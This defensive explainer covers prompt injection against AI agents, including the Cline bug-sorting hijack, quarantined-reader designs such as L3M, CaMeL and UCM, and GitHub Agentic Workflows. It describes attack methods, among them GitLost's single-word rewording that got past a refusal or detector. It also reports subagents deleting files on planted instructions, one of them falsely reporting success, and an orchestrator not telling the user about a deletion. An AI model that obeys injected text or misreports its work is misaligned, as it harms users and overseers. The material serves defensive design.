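Limiting the agent to reading files would have stopped the attack earlier, because the agent could not have installed or run anything. Removing all its tools would have done the same, since it could only have received the issue and returned a label. In either case, the attacker could still have hijacked the agent and made it mark a serious bug report as trivial.

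A bug-sorting agent also needs a way to deliver its answer. Khan recommended limiting Claude to reading files and making the GitHub requests it needed for the job. That agent can do more than the file reader in the table. If hijacked, it might comment under the project's name, close genuine reports or publish something it had read. Those are much smaller problems than a stolen release token, and maintainers can undo most of them.

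Some of the failures did not depend on the agent's tools. Restricting them could not have recovered the token once the intruder had it, or ensured that Cline deleted the right one. The nightly job would also have accepted tampered files from any other job that shared its cache. Cline has since stopped using the cache in jobs that handle publishing credentials and replaced its long-lived npm tokens with a system that ties each release to a particular automated run. It also says future automation of this kind will be read-only and have no shell access.

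### Why the damage per hijack matters

An agent that falls for one hostile input in a thousand, about the single-attempt rate Anthropic reported for Fable 5.1, has about a 63% chance of being hijacked at least once if it reads 1,000 such inputs (1 − 0.999^1000). Making the model ten times harder to hijack lowers that chance to about 9.5%, but it returns to 63% once the agent has read 10,000 hostile inputs. Such inputs seem to be getting more common. McKerchar cites a Google study of public web pages that found 32% more malicious injection attempts in February 2026 than in November 2025.

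The formula is again based on independent attempts. Real attempts are related, so the true chance of a hijack can be higher or lower than the formula gives. If an attacker sends 1,000 copies of one message and the model always reacts the same way, either all of them succeed or all of them fail, so the chance of any hijack is only 0.1%.

An attacker who learns from failures can do far better than 63%. *New prompt injection papers* (Willison, 2025) describes a study in which researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other institutions attacked 12 published defenses, adapting their methods to each one. They got past most of the defenses more than 90% of the time, and human attackers defeated all 12. An attacker can also test an attack privately first. Khan's hostile title worked in every test on the copied repository, so a real attacker would have known what to expect before opening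 an issue on the original.

The average number of hijacks depends less on how the inputs are related. With 1,000 inputs and a 0.1% chance of a hijack for each, the average is 1,000 × 0.001 = 1, whether the inputs are independent or identical. If they are identical, there is a small chance of 1,000 hijacks instead of a large chance of one or two. If each hijack does damage *D*, the expected damage is *D*, or somewhat less when later hijacks only repeat the harm of the first.

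The agent's owner doesn't know how many hostile inputs will arrive or how effective they will be. But the owner chooses the agent's tools, and that choice limits how large the damage *D* can be. For Cline's agent, *D* included control of the company's releases. For an agent that could only read files and send its answer to a maintainer, *D* would have been closer to a few hours of wasted work.

### Meta's Agents Rule of Two

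Tracing every effect takes time, and developers often want a quicker test. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers one. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, it recommends that an agent have no more than two of these properties in a single session:

- A: it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

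An agent that needs to read untrusted content, access private data and communicate externally should not run unsupervised. Meta's example is an email assistant that a spam message could hijack. The developer could remove the first ability by letting the assistant read only messages from trusted senders, or the second by running it in a test environment without real data. To restrict the third, the developer could let it send mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft.

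The rule resembles the lethal trifecta, but its third property also covers changes, an addition that Willison welcomed.

Every agent in the table reads untrusted text, so each can have B or C but not both. The full-access agent has both and fails. The file reader passes even if the code it reads is private, as long as its report stays inside the organization. If the harness posts that report on a public page, the agent is also communicating externally, so it fails. The agent with no tools passes if its report stays inside the organization or if it receives no private data.

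Whether the workspace-write agent passes depends on what it works on. It has C because it changes files. If it works on a disposable copy of a public project, it doesn't have B and passes. With the same settings on a company's private code, it has all three properties and needs supervision.

A developer could easily have misapplied the rule to Cline's agent. The agent had A and C, but someone who looked only at its GitHub permissions might have decided that it lacked B, since the code was public and the publishing credentials belonged to another job. They would have had to trace the shared cache to see that the agent could reach those credentials. The rule helps developers judge an agent's effects only after they have identified them.

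The words "in a single session" leave another gap. One session might read a hostile web page and save a note to memory without touching anything sensitive. A later session might load that note and work on private systems without opening any outside page. Each session seems to obey the rule, but the attacker's text has reached an agent that has private data and can act. Closing the gap means treating anything an exposed session saved as untrustworthy input for the next one. This fits Meta's stated aim of breaking the path from A through B to C.

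Supervision is also a limited safeguard. Meta acknowledges that users may confirm a warning without reading it, and that the rule poorly suits some popular uses, such as agents working in the background, because a person can't keep stepping in. McKerchar argues that the capabilities people most want from agents tend to require all three properties.

Meta classes misinformation in an agent's answers as a lower-consequence outcome of prompt injection and doesn't claim that the rule prevents it. That classification is reasonable when a person reads the answer and can check it, but harder to accept when the answer goes straight to another agent that can run shell commands.

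## Can a stronger agent trust what a restricted reader reports?

A restricted reader normally writes up its findings in prose for the agent that started it, which can edit files and run commands. If a bug report has hijacked the reader, the write-up can contain a new injection aimed at that agent. Taking tools away from the reader doesn't prevent this, because it can write the injection without them.

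One solution is to stop the reader from returning sentences. A quarantined reader is a subagent with almost no permissions. Only this subagent reads the untrusted text, and it returns a constrained answer, such as yes or no. An ordinary program checks the answer before passing it to the orchestrator, the agent or program that starts subagents and uses their results. The check can guarantee that the answer contains no new instructions, but not that it is true, so how far the orchestrator can rely on the answer depends on what the orchestrator will use it for.

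### How a quarantined reader works

Eisenach, George and colleagues (2026), in *L3M*, describe a quarantined reader for an agent that sorts bug reports. L3M is a harness that researchers at Amazon wrote in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. The reader works in five steps:

1. The bug-sorting agent starts a small program instead of opening the report itself.
2. The program fetches the report and starts a new subagent that has no access to the project or the network.
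3. The program gives the subagent the report and one question, such as whether the report describes a new fault in a particular part of the software.
4. The program converts the reply to "yes", "no" or "unclear". Any other reply counts as "unclear", and so does a crash or a timeout.
5. The program passes that one word to the bug-sorting agent and discards the subagent.

Suppose the report contains an instruction to push a change to the project's main branch. The subagent may try to obey, but it has no tool for pushing changes. If it repeats the instruction in its reply, the program replaces the reply with "unclear". The program only compares the reply with a fixed list, so more persuasive wording can't get anything else through.

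The designer has to choose the possible answers before the subagent reads the report. If the subagent could suggest its own categories, a hijacked subagent could write an instruction as a category name.

The orchestrator must also have no other way to read the untrusted text. L3M doesn't force an agent to use the reader, and Eisenach and colleagues point out that an agent that also fetches the page will read the injection anyway. Cline's bug-sorting job put each issue's title directly into its agent's prompt, so a quarantined reader for the rest of the issue would not have stopped that attack.

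### From the dual-LLM pattern to CaMeL

Simon Willison described this division of work in 2023 as the dual-LLM (large language model) pattern. A privileged model has the tools and never reads untrusted text, which goes to a quarantined model without tools. An ordinary program passes data between them.

If the user asks for a summary of an email, the quarantined model writes the summary and the program stores it under a label such as `$summary1`. The privileged model sees only the label. It can have the program show `$summary1` to the user, and the program then replaces the label with the text.

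Separating the privileged model from the quarantined model protects the plan but not the data the plan uses. Suppose the user asks an agent to send a report to the address in the latest meeting notes. A hijacked quarantined model can supply the attacker's address under the expected label, and the privileged model then sends the report there because it can't see the address.

CaMeL, which researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025, adds a check on the data. Its privileged model turns the user's request into a short program before any model has read the untrusted text. An interpreter runs that program and calls the quarantined model whenever it needs to extract a value. The interpreter records where every value came from and checks those records against a security policy before each tool call. If a policy allowed the report to go only to people who can already open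 it, the interpreter would not send it to the attacker's address without the user's consent.

Planning everything in advance makes the plan hard to hijack, but the agent then can't easily adapt it. This is a particular problem on websites, where an agent often can't tell what to click until it has seen the page.

### Hiding strangers' text on a web page

Web pages mix the site's own buttons and menus with comments, reviews and advertisements from other people. In *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees*, Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues (2026) describe a system, UCM, that replaces untrusted text and images with labeled placeholders before the agent sees the page. The agent still sees the page's layout and can click on a placeholder that stands for a link or button.

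If the agent needs information from a hidden comment, it names the placeholder, asks a question in its own words and chooses a type of answer. The answer can be true or false, a whole number, a decimal number, a date, or one item from a list. A quarantined model reads that one comment and replies. UCM discards the model's reasoning and passes on the answer only if it matches the requested type. The agent can ask new questions as it works, whereas the program in the L3M example asks a question its designer chose.

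The researchers tested UCM on ten websites of their own, including a bank, a forum and an email service. Each site had ten tasks, half of which required hidden text. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did about as well with masking as without it. The typical cost of a task rose by 5% to 84%, depending on the model and the type of task. Around 15% of tasks became cheaper, which the researchers attribute to the agent seeing less clutter.

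Constrained answers were not enough for four of the 41 kinds of task tested on GitLab, a site for hosting code. The models marked these four as unsolvable because they needed free text, such as a contributor's name or email address. When the researchers let the quarantined model return text with the user's approval, the agents regained their full performance. The protection then depends on the user noticing an injection, which is a weak point if approval requests become as frequent as Claude Code's permission prompts.

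In a separate test, Nikolić and colleagues planted attacks in GitLab issues with 12 goals, such as deleting a project or adding the attacker's login key to the user's account. They first had to strengthen the attacks because the originals no longer worked on recent models. Against an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, the attacks succeeded 17% of the time with no defense, 8% with a warning in the prompt, and never with UCM. The first two figures each have a margin of 8 points. The zero follows from UCM's design, since the hostile text never reached the agent and the quarantined model couldn't return a sentence.

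UCM's guarantee holds only if someone correctly marks every untrusted part of the page. The researchers assume an honest site owner does this. They needed only 15 to 30 rules for each site they marked by hand. When they deliberately left one issue description unmasked, the attack success rate rose from zero to 6%, close to the rate for the warning prompt alone.

They also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 do the marking. They first removed all the page's text so that an injection couldn't influence the result, which left the model to judge from the page's structure. It found every kind of untrusted element on Reddit but missed about 7% of them on Booking.com and 11% on GitLab. An attacker who can write in one of the missed places can reach the agent directly.

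### Letting a disposable agent read first

In a simpler arrangement, a disposable agent reads the text first, and the main agent reads it afterwards if nothing looks wrong. Block, the payments company that created the open-source agent goose, uses this to vet skills, which are packages of instructions that add abilities to an agent. This account comes from *Sandboxed delegates for safely processing untrusted input*, a proposal on goose's GitHub page by a developer using the name tlongwell-block.

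Block's evaluator starts a subagent and tells it which file to read. It treats the subagent's output as untrusted and checks it for signs of a hijack. If it finds any, it reports a critical risk and never opens the skill itself.

The proposal would bring such subagents, called sandboxed delegates, to other uses of goose. A delegate's only tool would read files and folders inside the working directory. It would have no shell, no network access and no way to write files, and goose's own code would enforce these limits. The delegate would have to return its findings as structured data, which a program would check against a schema that specifies the fields and the kind of value each can hold.

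A hijacked delegate can pass the schema check by filling in every field correctly, so tlongwell-block's claim that the schema would make detecting a hijack deterministic is too optimistic. The proposal acknowledges that a delegate could still mislead the agent that started it, and says the gain is reducing the worst case from running arbitrary code to misleading text. It recommends delegates for occasional decisions, such as installing a skill or reviewing a pull request, because each delegate requires extra model calls. In a reply, another user suggested that a second, more suspicious subagent review the delegate's summary.

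When tlongwell-block wrote the proposal, goose could already limit a subagent's tools and check the output of its recipes, which are saved tasks, against a schema. The design still needed the reading tool and a way to apply the schema check to delegates. goose's *Using Extensions* lists Summon, an extension that starts subagents, but no reader, so the reading tool may not be available.

Block's method gives less protection than a quarantined reader does, because the evaluator reads the skill itself once the first reader's output looks clean. An injection might hijack the evaluator without affecting the first reader, or it might hijack the first reader and make it return an ordinary-looking report.

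*WebMCP-Phalanx* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar arrangement for WebMCP, a draft standard that lets web pages offer tools to agents. An agent without tools inspects the descriptions and results of suspicious tools, then forwards whatever passes to the main agent, which can use tools. This blocked all 80 injections in tool descriptions and 78 of 80 in tool results. In the other two cases, a malicious tool's name prompted the main agent to call the tool before the inspection finished. The researchers recommend delaying every call until the inspecting agent has checked all the descriptions.

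Forwarding the text lets the main agent do work that depends on exact wording, which it can't do with constrained answers. But any injection the inspector misses reaches an agent with tools, whereas one that gets past a quarantined reader's defenses can only produce a wrong answer.

### How much influence an attacker keeps

One way to compare these answers is by how many bits of information they can carry. A reader that must choose one of *m* possible answers can send at most log₂ *m* bits, and an attacker who has hijacked the reader controls all of those bits.

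| Answer the program accepts | Most information per answer | What a hijacked reader can do |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 1 bit | Choose the wrong one |
| Yes, no or unclear | 1.58 bits | Choose the wrong one |
| One of ten options | 3.32 bits | Choose the wrong one |
| A whole number from 0 to 1,000 | 9.97 bits | Report a false number |
| 200 characters of plain English text | About 1,300 bits | Write new instructions |

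These figures assume that only the answer gets through. Eisenach and colleagues give a limit of log₂ 3 bits for L3M's reader, provided that its timing and failures reveal nothing more. For example, an orchestrator that reacted differently to slow answers would give the attacker an extra signal.

Each additional question lets the attacker send more information to the orchestrator. With *n* questions and *m* possible answers to each, the attacker can choose among *m*^*n* combinations, which carry *n* log₂ *m* bits. Twenty yes-or-no questions allow more than a million combinations. An orchestrator that asked for a hidden name one letter at a time would eventually rebuild whatever text the attacker wanted it to read.

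UCM therefore allows at most five questions about each hidden element per task and at most ten options in a list, so the answers about one element carry up to 16.6 bits. But the limit applies to each element separately, so an attacker who has written 40 comments could control up to 664 bits, or about 100 characters of text. UCM also tells the agent not to guess names or spell out text through repeated questions. This is only an instruction in a prompt, but the agent hasn't read the hostile text.

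Counting bits shows how many outcomes an attacker can choose from, but not how harmful those outcomes are. To find the possible harm, a developer can list each answer the program accepts and what the orchestrator will do after it, then assume that the attacker will get the worst outcome. If "no" sends a bug report to the bottom of a queue, the worst outcome is a delay. But a one-bit answer can also destroy a customer's records, if a program deletes them when the reader reports that nobody needs them any more.

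### Why a valid answer can be false

Suppose a reader must return three fields about a bug report. The schema allows three words for the first field, a number from 1 to 5 for the second and up to 200 characters for the third. The report describes a serious new fault, but it hijacks the reader, which returns this:

```
{
  "new_fault": "no",
  "severity": 1,
  "summary": "Spelling mistake in the help page."
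}
```

The answer passes the schema check because every field has the right form, but the values in all three fields are false. The summary could also have contained instructions, since a free-text field still lets untrusted text reach the stronger agent.

Nikolić and colleagues assumed that an attacker could make UCM's quarantined model return anything of the right type, and looked for ways that false answers could do harm. Most of the attacks they found only disrupted the user's task, but two threatened security. In one, the user asks the agent to invite a colleague to a project called "dotfiles". The agent can't see the project names, so it asks the quarantined model about each project in turn and acts on the first "true". If the model falsely answers "true" for a project the attacker planted, the agent invites the colleague to that project instead.

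The other attack gives a stranger access to the user's project. The attacker registers a username that starts like the intended person's, so that both appear in the search results, and gets the quarantined model to confirm the wrong one. These attacks are hard to carry out because the attacker has to predict the task and influence the model using only a name. The researchers suggest asking about all the candidates at once and treating more than one match as a sign of tampering. For exact names, a developer could avoid the problem by using ordinary code instead of a language model to compare the hidden name with the requested one.

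Programs can test other claims in the same way. If a reader says a fault is on a certain line of a file, a program can check that the file and line exist. If the reader quotes the bug report, a program can search the report for the quotation. tlongwell-block recommends checking a delegate's answers against the source instead of trusting its prose. A program should make that comparison, because a model that reads the source to check the answers is exposed to the same injection. Programs can't check some judgments this way, such as whether a code change is safe.

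A false answer does less damage when an orchestrator combines it with many other answers. UCM asks about each product review in a separate call, so a hostile review can affect only its own score. With scores from 1 to 5, an attacker who controls *k* of *n* reviews can move the average by at most 4*k*/*n*. Two hostile reviews out of 50 can move it by at most 0.16 points. If one model read all 50 reviews together, a single hostile review could hijack it and set the average to any value.

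### When "approve" merges the change

A code reviewer's verdict can do far more damage than a false product score. Suppose a project uses the reviewer with only Read, Grep and Glob to judge changes that strangers submit. A separate program receives the reviewer's answer, "approve" or "reject", and uses its own credentials to merge approved changes into the project. The reviewer has no write tool, but an attacker who submits a malicious change only needs it to answer "approve", and text inside the change may be enough to make it do so.

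The verdict therefore has the effect of a write tool. If the project automatically publishes whatever it merges, the verdict also controls its releases. The merging program is a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler. A developer who applies Meta's Rule of Two should count the reviewer as able to change state through the merge, even though its tool list doesn't include merging.

L3M uses a model's verdict to permit actions in a similar way. Before an agent makes certain risky tool calls, a reviewer model with no tools reads the call and the agent's reason for it, then answers "safe" or "wild". If the answer is "safe", the agent can go ahead without asking a person. If it is "wild", the agent can change its plan, drop the call or argue for it, and a person decides if the two models still disagree. In unattended sessions, L3M refuses disputed calls by default. It also treats a missing verdict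 as "wild", so an attacker can't get a call through by making the reviewer crash.

An attacker who gets the reviewer to answer "safe" can still get the call through. The reviewer also depends on the agent's explanation, which may leave out that a value came from an untrusted page. Eisenach and colleagues therefore rely on the agent's permissions to limit what an approved call can do, and don't treat review as a security boundary.

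The merging program in the example needs a similar limit. The project could require a maintainer's approval as well as the reviewer's, so that a hijacked reviewer could approve a bad change but couldn't merge it alone. It could also restrict automatic merges to files where a bad change would do little harm. Rejections are less dangerous because they only delay a change, but an attacker who can comment on someone else's security fix might use a hijacked reviewer to hold it up.

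An approval should also apply only to the exact version that the reviewer read. Otherwise, an attacker could submit something harmless, wait for approval and then add malicious code. L3M prevents this for Makefiles, which contain instructions for building software. When a person approves a Makefile, L3M records its hash, a short value calculated from the file's contents. Any later edit changes the hash and cancels the approval.

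### When one subagent checks another

Many orchestrators ask a second subagent to check the first one's work. Anthropic warned in May 2026 that this kind of system can introduce a new way to inject instructions. Subagents can protect the main agent by turning untrusted text into structured facts. But if the main agent trusts their reports more than raw tool results because they come from within its own system, an attacker who hijacks a subagent gains that extra trust. It is safer to trust a report no more than the least trustworthy text the subagent read.

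*Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested how orchestrators handle conflicting reports. The researchers ran 1,890 tasks on 16 combinations of model and harness. The orchestrator could change files only through four subagents, one of which had secretly been given a harmful or careless goal. When evidence from another subagent contradicted that subagent's risky advice, the orchestrators still acted on the advice in 72% of cases on average. A language model judged the results, and on this measure it agreed with human experts in 93% of a sample of 96 runs.

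Getting recommendations from more subagents helped only a little. When one subagent recommended a dangerous action, a safer recommendation was available in 84% of tasks, but it determined the outcome in only 25%.

The orchestrators were also influenced by labels showing each subagent's model family. They obtained the risky subagent's answer in 26% of tasks when the labels were correct and in 75% when they were reversed. When Mao and colleagues gave one orchestrator model, Minimax-M3, proof that the labels were genuine, harm at the end of the tasks rose in all three harnesses, though only slightly in one. Proof of a subagent's identity doesn't show whether something it read has hijacked it.

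In one run, the user wanted Python programming advice from a page that also contained an instruction to delete a file. The first subagent deleted the file and returned the advice. The orchestrator sent a second subagent to check the work. The second subagent opened the same page, confirmed that the advice matched, and also followed the instruction to delete the file. The orchestrator accepted both reports and didn't tell the user about the deletion. Both subagents used Minimax-M2.5. The researchers had given only one subagent in the task a harmful goal, so at least one of these two obeyed the page without having been given such a goal.

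In another run, the first subagent made a file read-only, as the user had asked. The second was supposed to verify this, but it followed an instruction planted in the agent's memory and made a configuration file writable by everyone on the computer. It then reported that the check had succeeded. The orchestrator relied on that report and never looked at the configuration file.

Both of these checkers had tools that could do more than read. With read-only tools, they could not have deleted the file or changed its permissions, but they could still have reported that all was well. Giving the checker a different model may reduce the chance that one injection affects both subagents. Mao and colleagues found that orchestrators kept preferring the risky answer in 24% of cases when the correction came from a subagent in the same model family, but in only 3% when it came from another family.

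The timing of the check also mattered. Among tasks where all four subagents had reported and some evidence contradicted the risky advice, the risk spread in 13% of cases when the orchestrator changed course before the first action and in 57% when it did so afterwards. A subagent that can only propose changes gives the orchestrator time to check before anything happens.

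## Can a read-only agent propose changes for another program to make?

An agent without write access can still get a bug report answered or a file corrected if another program makes the change. In a staged write, the agent saves its proposal as data, such as the text of a comment or a list of edits. A separate program with write access checks the proposal and applies it if it passes. This stops a hijacked agent from making changes that fail the check, but an attacker may still be able to do harm with a change that passes.

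GitHub built a product on this idea, GitHub Agentic Workflows. It entered technical preview in February and became generally available on October 28, 2026 (Rojas, 2026, *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability*). A user describes a task in plain English, and a compiler turns the description into jobs for GitHub Actions, the automation service that also ran Cline's bug-sorting agent. The agent can be Claude, Codex or GitHub's own Copilot. In *Under the hood*, GitHub's account of the design, the engineers assume the agent will try to read and change things it shouldn't and will misuse any legitimate channel it has.

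### One run, from bug report to comment

Suppose an open-source project wants an agent to reply to new bug reports. The settings at the top of its workflow file might look like this, in simplified form:

```
on:
  issues:
    types: [opened]
permissions:
  contents: read
  issues: read
tools:
  github:
    repos: "example/app"
    min-integrity: none
safe-outputs:
  add-comment:
    max: 1
```

The `on` lines start a run when someone opens an issue. The `permissions` lines let the agent's job read the project's code and issues but not change them. Under `tools`, `repos` limits the agent's GitHub tools to one repository, and `min-integrity` sets how trusted an author must be for the agent to see their text. The last three lines allow one comment per run. The plain-English instructions go below these settings.

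GitHub's *Security Architecture* divides a run into separate jobs, which here would work as follows:

1. The first job checks the role of whoever triggered the run and skips the rest if that role isn't permitted. A workflow that answers strangers has to admit them at this point.
2. The next job cleans the issue's text. It disables mentions that would notify other users, converts HTML tags to harmless text, and removes links to unapproved sites. An instruction in plain English passes through unchanged.
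3. The agent reads the issue and the code, then saves its proposed comment to a file. Before the job ends, a program removes known secrets from the agent's files and uploads them.
4. A second agent inspects the proposal for threats.
5. If the proposal passes, a job with permission to write to issues posts the comment.

The saved proposal is a line of structured data, along these lines:

```
{"type": "add_comment", "issue": 41, "body": "Version 2.1 fixes this."}
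```

Under GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026), each writing job should have only the permissions its type of change needs. For example, the job that posts comments can't change code, so even a proposal that made it malfunction could do only limited damage.

"Read-only" here describes the agent's access to GitHub. The agent can still run programs and write files on its temporary machine, as it must to build software or run tests. This makes it more useful than the reviewer with only Read, Grep and Glob, but also lets an attacker do more if they hijack it.

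GitHub limits the danger by keeping credentials out of the agent's container. The agent reaches its language model through a proxy that holds the model's access key, and reaches GitHub through a gateway that holds the GitHub token. A firewall allows other network traffic only to listed sites. A hijacked agent can't send the GitHub token to an attacker, but it can still use the gateway to read anything that the token and the gateway's rules allow.

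### Filtering text by its author

The `min-integrity` setting controls which GitHub content the agent can see, based on who wrote it and whether a maintainer has endorsed it. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes four settings, each of which admits everything the one above it does:

| Setting | Content it adds |
|---|---|
| `merged` | Merged pull requests and commits on the main branch |
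| `approved` | Anything from the project's owners, members and collaborators |
| `unapproved` | Text from other contributors, including first-time ones |
| `none` | Text from users with no history in the project |

The gateway removes anything below the chosen level before it reaches the model. The check is deterministic, so a stranger can't pass it with better wording. Public repositories use `approved` by default. Maintainers can admit a particular issue by adding a label or, if the workflow allows it, a thumbs-up. A thumbs-down overrides both, and the gateway removes everything from blocked users at any setting.

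The filter is most useful for tasks that don't need strangers' text. An agent that tidies code can run at `merged` and never see an unreviewed comment. The bug-report workflow can't do this, because many of its reports come from people with no history in the project. GitHub Next suggests `unapproved` for sorting issues, but that setting excludes those people. A project could instead keep the `approved` setting and have a maintainer label each report before the agent reads it, but labeling takes some of the time the agent was supposed to save.

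The gateway filters the results of the agent's GitHub tools. A workflow can also put the cleaned text of the triggering issue directly into the prompt, as Cline's did with issue titles, so a workflow author who relies on the filter should keep that text out of the prompt.

GitHub also uses these levels to protect the memory that agents keep between runs. Runs at different levels save their data in separate branches. Without this separation, a hijacked run that had read a stranger's issue could leave instructions for a later run that was supposed to see only trusted text.

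### Checks that follow fixed rules

Most of the checks on a proposal are ordinary code, and the simplest is a list of permitted operations. The example workflow lists only comments, so the writing job won't open a pull request or change a label, however the agent words the proposal. Proposals for other repositories also need explicit permission.

The second rule limits how many changes a run can make. GitHub's example is a cap of three pull requests, which would stop a hijacked agent from flooding the maintainers with them. But the cap applies to each run, and an attacker can start more runs by opening more issues. A default daily budget of 5,000 AI credits, worth $50, also limits the total. In the sample figures on GitHub's project page, most runs use between 25 and 39 credits, so the budget would still allow roughly 130 to 200 runs a day, enough to post a lot of unwanted comments.

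A third check removes links to sites that the workflow doesn't allow, including links to fake login pages and links that carry stolen data in the address. It can't determine whether the rest of the comment is true or suitable for publication.

To remove secrets, a program searches the agent's files for the exact values of the credentials the workflow uses and masks all but the first three characters of each match. It would catch an access key copied into a comment, but not the same key written backwards or a password that someone had left in the source code without registering it as a secret. GitHub can also search for text that looks like a credential, but acknowledges that this may miss unfamiliar formats.

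A change can satisfy all of these rules and still be a bad idea. GitHub acknowledges in the specification that an agent may produce plausible but inappropriate content within its limits, and recommends monitoring and periodic review. The usual safeguard for a code change is to let the writing job only open a pull request, which a maintainer can read before merging. A comment, however, is public as soon as the job posts it.

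### The check that depends on a model

Threat detection is meant to catch what the fixed rules miss. By default, it uses the same kind of agent as the workflow, prompted to look for leaked credentials, malicious code and actions outside the task. This agent has no write access. It reads the proposed changes and the original instructions, then returns a pass or fail. A workflow author can also add conventional scanners to the same job, which apply their own fixed rules.

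An attacker who controls the first agent can write text that the second agent, the detector, will read. An injection in that text could make the detector return "pass", just as one could make the code reviewer return "approve" and so merge a change. The attack may be easier if both agents use the same model.

A detector can also return "pass" without being hijacked, because a harmful proposal can look ordinary. For example, a comment might quote a short text file that contains no credentials or malicious code. To flag the comment, the detector would have to detect that the file came from a private repository and that the comment would be public.

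Threat detection still makes an attack harder, and it is the only automatic check here that is based on a comment's meaning. But the fixed rules and the permissions are what limit the damage. By November 2026, GitHub let workflow authors choose whether a detected threat blocks the change or sends it for review.

### GitLost: a permitted comment publishes private files

On July 6, 2026, Sasi Levi of the security company Noma Security published *GitLost*, which describes an attack on GitHub Agentic Workflows. The workflow in the attack started when someone assigned an issue to a person or agent. Its agent read the issue and replied with a public comment. The agent could also read the organization's other repositories, including private ones.

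The researchers opened an issue in a public repository, posing as a sales executive with follow-up questions from a customer meeting. They mixed ordinary requests with questions about the README, or introductory file, of two repositories, one public and one private. An automated process assigned the issue, which started the workflow. The agent fetched both files and put their contents in its reply, which appeared as a comment on the public page.

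Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) notes that Noma ran the test on its own repositories, so no outside organization lost data. The private README was only a few words long, but a single comment can hold a much longer file, and an attacker could have asked for source code instead.

The agent had no direct write access to GitHub. MCP Directory's *GitLost* reproduces the workflow's settings, which gave the agent permission to read code, issues and pull requests and to propose a comment. Its GitHub tools were in read-only mode. It couldn't have changed the private repository, but the attacker only needed it to copy something it could read into a comment it was allowed to propose. A separate job with valid credentials then published the comment.

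The demonstration that Willison publicized in May 2025 followed much the same course, from a public issue through private repositories to public text, except that the agent opened the pull request itself. Having a separate program do the final write didn't change the result, because the program didn't check where the comment's contents had come from.

| Check on the proposal | Depends on a model? | Why the comment got through |
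|---|---|---|
| Permitted operations | No | The workflow allowed comments |
| Number of changes | No | The attack needed only one |
| Link removal | No | The leaked text needed no link |
| Secret removal | No | The README was private but wasn't a registered credential |
| Threat detection | Yes | The detector didn't block it |

Noma's first attempts failed. According to Levi, adding one ordinary linking word to the request made the model reframe its answer instead of refusing. Accounts differ on which defense this defeated. Expert Insights attributes the earlier refusals to the agent's own model, while MCP Directory reports that the word got the request past the threat-detection job. Levi's description fits the agent's model better, because the detector doesn't answer requests. Either way, the comment had to get past the detector, which MCP Directory reports was active.

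The settings list Claude Opus 4.6 as the model, although Expert Insights refers to Copilot. A newer model might well have refused the reworded request too, but any attacker who found wording that worked could still have moved the private file's contents to the public page.

### A flaw in the product or in the settings?

Noma calls GitLost a critical vulnerability in GitHub's product. Levi thinks the system failed to keep a stranger's text separate from its operator's instructions, and that the guardrails GitHub had added for this situation didn't work. An outsider with no access to the private repository could read part of it just by opening an issue.

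MCP Directory quotes several developers who objected in comments on Noma's test issue. The permissions in the workflow file covered only the repository where the workflow ran. To reach the private repository, the researchers had created a separate token with wider access and given it to the agent. GitHub's documentation already told users to limit access to the repositories a workflow needs. On this reading, GitLost shows the result of ignoring that advice.

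MCP Directory accepts the point about the token but replies that any demonstration has to create the conditions it tests. The important question is how many real organizations use the same setup, and nobody has published a count. The setup is plausible because one token for the whole organization is more convenient than a separate one for each repository.

The critics are right about the immediate cause, since a narrower token would have prevented the leak, but that doesn't show that the product's protections were adequate. A user could reasonably conclude that a read-only agent with one permitted comment, several automatic checks and a firewall couldn't publish private files. GitHub's specification, issued seven weeks earlier, listed leaked credentials and writes to the wrong repository among its main threats. GitLost was neither, because the private text wasn't a credential and the comment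 went to the right repository.

GitHub's initial response was limited. The Next Web's *'GitLost'* reported that GitHub had neither answered questions from the news site The Register nor added a documentation note that Noma had proposed about sharing keys between repositories. Forkast and Kiteworks, in *GitHub's AI Agent Leaked Private Code With One Word*, report that GitHub did update its documentation. According to Forkast, GitHub issued no security advisory or public statement.

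### Which remedies break the chain

Narrowing the read token is the most reliable remedy. If the token covers only the public repository, GitHub's servers refuse the request for the private file, even if the agent follows malicious instructions in the issue. The `repos` setting adds a second limit at the gateway, and one of its options excludes all private repositories. A hijacked agent could still post something false or embarrassing under the project's name, but it would have no private code to publish.

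The drawback is that the agent can't use private material to answer public questions. *GitLost flaw lets attackers trick GitHub AI agent into leaking private repos* quotes Levi's explanation that organizations give agents wide read access to let them draw on several repositories. A project that needs this could run two workflows. One would answer public issues using only public repositories, and the other would read private repositories and post its results only to employees. The private workflow would also have to avoid reading strangers' issues, which could still mislead it.

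Filtering the input would stop the attack earlier if it kept the stranger's issue away from the agent entirely, but that doesn't suit a workflow meant to answer strangers. Having a maintainer approve each issue first would only partly solve the problem, because a busy maintainer might have approved Noma's issue, which looked like a routine request from a colleague. The filter also lets through everything from a maintainer's account, even if an attacker has taken it over. GitHub Next acknowledges that the filter can't prevent leaks between repositories.

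SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026) lists Noma's recommendations, which include isolating users' text from the agent's instructions. Isolation may make a hijack less likely but can't rule one out.

A person who approves each public comment could have stopped the leak. According to Rojas, workflow authors can require a reviewer before any writing job runs. In Noma's test, the reply named the private repository, so an attentive reviewer would have had a good chance of noticing. If an attacker asked the agent to leave the name out, the reviewer would have to recognize the private text itself. Approval also works less well as requests become more frequent, as Anthropic found with Claude Code's permission prompts. Approval is easier to justify for a workflow that posts a few comments a week than for one that answers every bug report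 in a popular project.

GitHub could also track where information came from. GitHub Next describes a system that attaches secrecy tags to agents and data. An agent may write to a destination only if the destination has all of the agent's tags:

*S*(agent) ⊆ *S*(destination)

An agent allowed to read a private repository has that repository's tag. A public issue has no secrecy tags, so the rule would block the GitLost comment without anyone judging its wording. Applied this strictly, the rule would also block every other public comment from the agent, including harmless ones, because the agent has the tag whether or not it has opened a private file. When GitHub Next described the system, the system recorded these tags but didn't yet enforce the rule.

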